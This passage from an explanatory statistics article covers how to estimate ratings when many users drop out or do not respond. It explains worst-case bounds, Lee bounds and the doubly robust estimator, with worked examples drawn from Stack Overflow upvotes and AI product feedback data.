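| 0% | 36.0% | 58.0% |
| 72% | 47.5% | 53.7% |
| 90% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| 100% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The developer has to reach nearly everyone in the sample to establish the majority. Even if all 100 respond, choosing them at random from the 220 leaves a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

Coppock and colleagues used 72 follow-up replies to narrow their range in this way. They were comparing how polarized people thought the parties were, on a scale from 0 to 6, after reading one of two articles. Worst-case bounds on the difference ran from −1.54 to 1.71 without the replies and from −0.34 to 0.57 with them, less than a third as wide. The narrower range still included zero, so the study did not establish that the article had an effect, but it ruled out a large one.

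### Lee bounds for experiments

When an experiment's conditions lose different shares of people, researchers often use narrower limits called Lee bounds, after the economist David Lee. The method assumes that the condition affects completion in only one direction. If a new rating page only ever helps people finish, everyone who finishes with the old page would also have finished with the new one. The new page's completers also include extra people who would have dropped out with the old page. Removing these extra people would make the two groups comparable. Their number can be estimated, but not their identities, so the analyst removes that many people with the highest outcomes, then repeats the calculation removing those with the lowest instead.

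Suppose 100 people see each page. With the old page, 70 finish and 33 of them prefer X (47.1%). With the new page, 84 finish and 50 of them prefer X (59.5%). If the 14 extra people who finish with the new page all preferred X, support among the other 70 is 36/70, or 51.4%. If all 14 preferred Y, it is 50/70, or 71.4%. The new page therefore raises support for X by 4.3 to 24.3 points among people who would finish with either page. Lo and colleagues warn that an effect among such people can be extremely misleading if a researcher wants to know the effect on everyone.

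Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, used Lee bounds in an experiment on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The study did not involve AI feedback. The researchers randomly gave new questions zero, one or two anonymous upvotes and recorded whether their askers posted again within four weeks. Of a planned 33,600 questions, 10,744 were missing from the analysis, mostly because someone had deleted them. The loss was 32.8% for questions given no upvote, 31.5% for those given one and 28.5% for those given two. To make the groups comparable, the researchers trimmed 3.9% of the upvoted questions.

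| Outcome within four weeks | Estimated effect | Lee bounds, all upvoted questions | Lee bounds, one upvote only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked another question | 1.7 points | −1.3 to 2.8 | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Answered someone's question | 2.1 points | −1.2 to 2.9 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| Posted either | 2.7 points | 0.2 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 4.2 |

The bounds only partly confirm the effects, although Wachs and colleagues write that they do confirm them. For all upvoted questions together, the ranges for asking and for answering both include zero. The range for posting either stays positive, but its lower end of 0.2 points is smaller than the estimate's standard error of 0.7 points, so an effect that small could be due to chance. The results for a single upvote are firmer. A gap of less than three points in attrition was enough to cast doubt on effects of about two points, a size that many preference experiments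 look for.

Lee bounds fail when a condition keeps some people and drives others away. The two rating pages lost equal numbers of different people, so there would be no extra completers to remove, and both bounds would equal the false effect of 6.5 points. *Generalizing trimming bounds for endogenously missing outcome data using random forests* presents a version that uses recorded characteristics to narrow the bounds and loosen the assumption that a condition affects dropout in only one direction.

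### The doubly robust estimator

Ratings of AI products need a method that can use the content of unrated conversations, because the developer usually has the full text of what the user and the model wrote. Zeng and colleagues analyzed one such method, the doubly robust estimator. It combines a rating model, which predicts the score a message would receive, with a missingness model, which predicts the chance that anyone rates it. For each rated message, the analyst calculates:

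predicted rating + (actual rating − predicted rating) / chance of a rating

For an unrated message, the analyst uses the predicted rating alone. The estimate is the average over all messages.

Only one of the two models has to be right, as the first version of the running example shows. Suppose the rating model wrongly predicts 50% support for X in both groups. Completers' actual support is 10 points lower than predicted in A and 30 points higher in B. With correct completion probabilities, these errors are weighted properly, so the correction is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 30, or 2 points, and the estimate is 52%. If the rating model is right but the developer wrongly assumes everyone had a 78% chance of finishing, the prediction errors average zero within each group, and the estimate is again 52%. With both mistakes, the estimate is 47.7%, the same as with no correction.

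Zeng and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data in which the true average was 5. The table gives the typical error of three methods with 10,000 observations in clusters of 100.

| | Rating model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Missingness model wrong | 0.24 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| Rating model wrong | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Both models wrong | 1.44 | 1.64 | 1.61 |

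Zeng and colleagues also show why an analyst should treat all of one user's ratings as a cluster. A generous user tends to be generous every time, so ten ratings from one person provide less information than one rating from each of ten people. If 100 users give ten ratings each, and the correlation between two ratings by the same user is 0.2, the 1,000 ratings provide only as much information as about 357 independent ones. To allow for this, the analyst adds up each user's contributions to the estimate and measures how much the totals vary between users. In simulations, only the 95% confidence intervals calculated this way contained the true average 95% of the time.

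The researchers then used real ratings from OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset of 81,937 messages in 9,808 branching conversations. They treated each conversation, rather than each user, as a cluster and hid some ratings based on the messages' content. Averages of the remaining ratings were biased, and the doubly robust estimates came closer to the true averages for quality, creativity, humor and toxicity. For humor, the wider interval included the true average, but the interval that ignored clusters did not. When the chance that a rating was missing depended on the earlier conversation, the correction improved the estimates for three of the four measures.

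This test was easier than a real project because the researchers chose which ratings to hide, using only information available to their models. Users who stay silent because of an opinion they never express would violate the method's main assumption. In the second version of the running example, the doubly robust estimate is 49.6%, the same as the weighting estimate, because both of its models learn from the same distorted sample of completers. The estimator can also become unstable when ratings are very rare. Users of Google's coding assistant rated 0.6% of turns, so a typical rating there would have to represent about 167 turns.

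### What each method needs

| Method | Main assumption | Logged fields | Result in the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Among people with the same recorded characteristics, completion is unrelated to the judgment, and everyone has some chance of completing | Device, country and opening answers of everyone who started, and who finished | 49.6% |
| Worst-case bounds | The answer scale has a lowest and a highest value | Number who started, completed answers | 36.0% to 58.0% |
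| Random follow-up | People's answers do not change between attempts | Coded identifier, items shown, reason for ending, who was in the follow-up sample | 52.0% if everyone replies |
| Lee bounds | The condition affects completion in one direction only | Assigned condition, who finished, completed answers | Only for comparing conditions |
| Doubly robust estimator | The same as for weighting, but only one of the two models has to be right | User identifier, text of rated and unrated items, earlier turns, ratings | 49.6% |

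Lo and colleagues suggest using weighting and worst-case bounds together because the bounds, unlike weighting, don't depend on a model. In the second version, a developer who published only the weighted figure of 49.6% would confidently report the wrong majority. Publishing the range of 36.0% to 58.0% beside it would show that the majority is still uncertain, and that the next part of the budget should go to reaching the people who left.
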